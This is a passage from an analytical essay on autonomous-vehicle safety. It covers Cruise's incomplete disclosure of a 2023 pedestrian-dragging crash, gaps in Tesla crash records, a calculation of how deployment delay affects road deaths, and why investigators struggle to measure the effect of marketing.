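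On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a crash. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

The next day, Cruise employees met state and federal officials and played a video of the crash. They did not mention the dragging, although many of them knew about it. The company's early written reports to NHTSA left it out too. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise replied that it had shown the DMV the full video.

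GM, Cruise's owner, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In January 2024 the firm reported that Cruise had tried to show the whole video, but a poor internet connection had interrupted it in some meetings. Employees had planned to rely on the video alone and did not point out what the officials might have missed. The firm did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude, and said that senior managers had been preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the original collision.

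Cruise later paid NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete reports. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

This is good evidence that Cruise withheld information while trying to protect its reputation. Hype may have increased the temptation, because Cruise was expanding quickly and had run newspaper advertisements that summer with the headline "Humans are terrible drivers". But companies without grand visions also hide embarrassing facts. The concealment began after the crash, so it did not cause the woman's injuries, but other Cruise cars with the same software could have dragged someone else while regulators knew nothing about the fault.

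### Missing information about Tesla crashes

The public record on Tesla's crashes also has gaps. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash that killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member. Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged, but the details are redacted. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported the same problem in other federal records. Federal rules count a system as engaged if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a system reported as engaged may not have been steering when the car crashed.

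Companies can lawfully ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential, and Tesla has argued in court that competitors could exploit its crash data. In the Benavides case, the plaintiffs' expert recovered crash data that Tesla had said it could not find, though Tesla denied hiding it deliberately. This is less clear than Cruise's admission, but it leaves outsiders unable to check either Tesla's safety claims or its critics' accusations.

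### Whether delay costs lives

Companies often reply that excessive caution kills people too. In 2016 Elon Musk told reporters that if a negative article put people off autonomous cars, its writer was "killing people". The NTSB told the US Senate that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018 and that automation could significantly reduce that number. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND estimated in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that releasing driverless cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers would usually save more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect.

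A short calculation shows how much this might matter. It assumes that:

- without driverless cars, road deaths would stay at 36,560 a year;
- driverless cars kill 80 percent fewer people per mile, which is about Waymo's reduction in injury crashes (nobody yet knows the figure for deaths);
- their share of all driving starts at 1 percent and grows by one percentage point a year.

The cars would then prevent about 290 deaths in the first year, 580 in the second, and so on. If the rollout started a year later, they would prevent about 290 fewer deaths each year. Over ten years, the delay would result in about 2,900 additional deaths, far more than the crashes in this section caused.

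But hurrying can also cause delay. Suppose it brings the technology forward by six months but creates a 30 percent chance of a scandal that sets it back by two years. The expected gain is 0.5 years and the expected loss is 0.6, so hurrying leads to about 290 more deaths over the decade. If the chance of a scandal is below 25 percent, hurrying saves lives.

The calculation is for a delay to the whole industry, and a delay at one company matters much less. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months after the Tempe crash, and Cruise's driverless taxis never returned, but Waymo kept going. For the same reason, keeping two operators in each Uber car would probably have delayed the arrival of safe driverless taxis very little.

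The argument also depends on the car being safer than a human driver, and Uber's car wasn't known to be. The company's fleet had driven roughly 3 million miles when one of its cars killed Herzberg. At the average death rate for human drivers, the chance of at least one death over that distance is about 3 percent. One crash can't establish a rate, but Uber had little basis for claiming that its cars were already saving lives.

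If delay does harm, that is a reason to release a safer car, but describing the car accurately need not delay its release. Hype might save more people than modest advertising by selling more cars, but for driver assistance nobody knows whether the lives saved by those extra sales would outnumber the ones lost to overconfidence.

### Why investigations seldom isolate marketing

Investigators start with crashes, so they miss the trips where a driver stopped watching and nothing happened, or where the system prevented a collision. We therefore cannot tell from NHTSA's 211 frontal crashes whether Autopilot makes driving more or less dangerous overall. Serious crashes also attract more attention than minor ones. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports an investigation of nearly 2.6 million Teslas that ended with about 100 known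 crashes and no injuries.

Manufacturers' figures are incomplete in other ways. NHTSA found that Tesla receives automatic crash data mostly from crashes in which an airbag or similar device goes off, and only 18 percent of crashes reported to US police involve an airbag going off. Comparing Tesla's airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes would make its cars look more than five times as safe as they are.

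The effect of marketing is even harder to isolate. A car records speed, steering and braking, but not what its driver believed or which advertisements they had seen. Investigators can't question drivers who died, and survivors may exaggerate how much they trusted the car. NHTSA's main power is to order companies to fix defects, so its investigators have more reason to examine a car's warning system than its advertising.

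Tesla's name changes in California may offer a better test. Researchers could compare how often drivers ignored the car's attention warnings before and after the change, in California and in states where the names changed later or not at all. They would have to separate the effect of the names from that of software updates released at the same time, and they would need data that only Tesla has.
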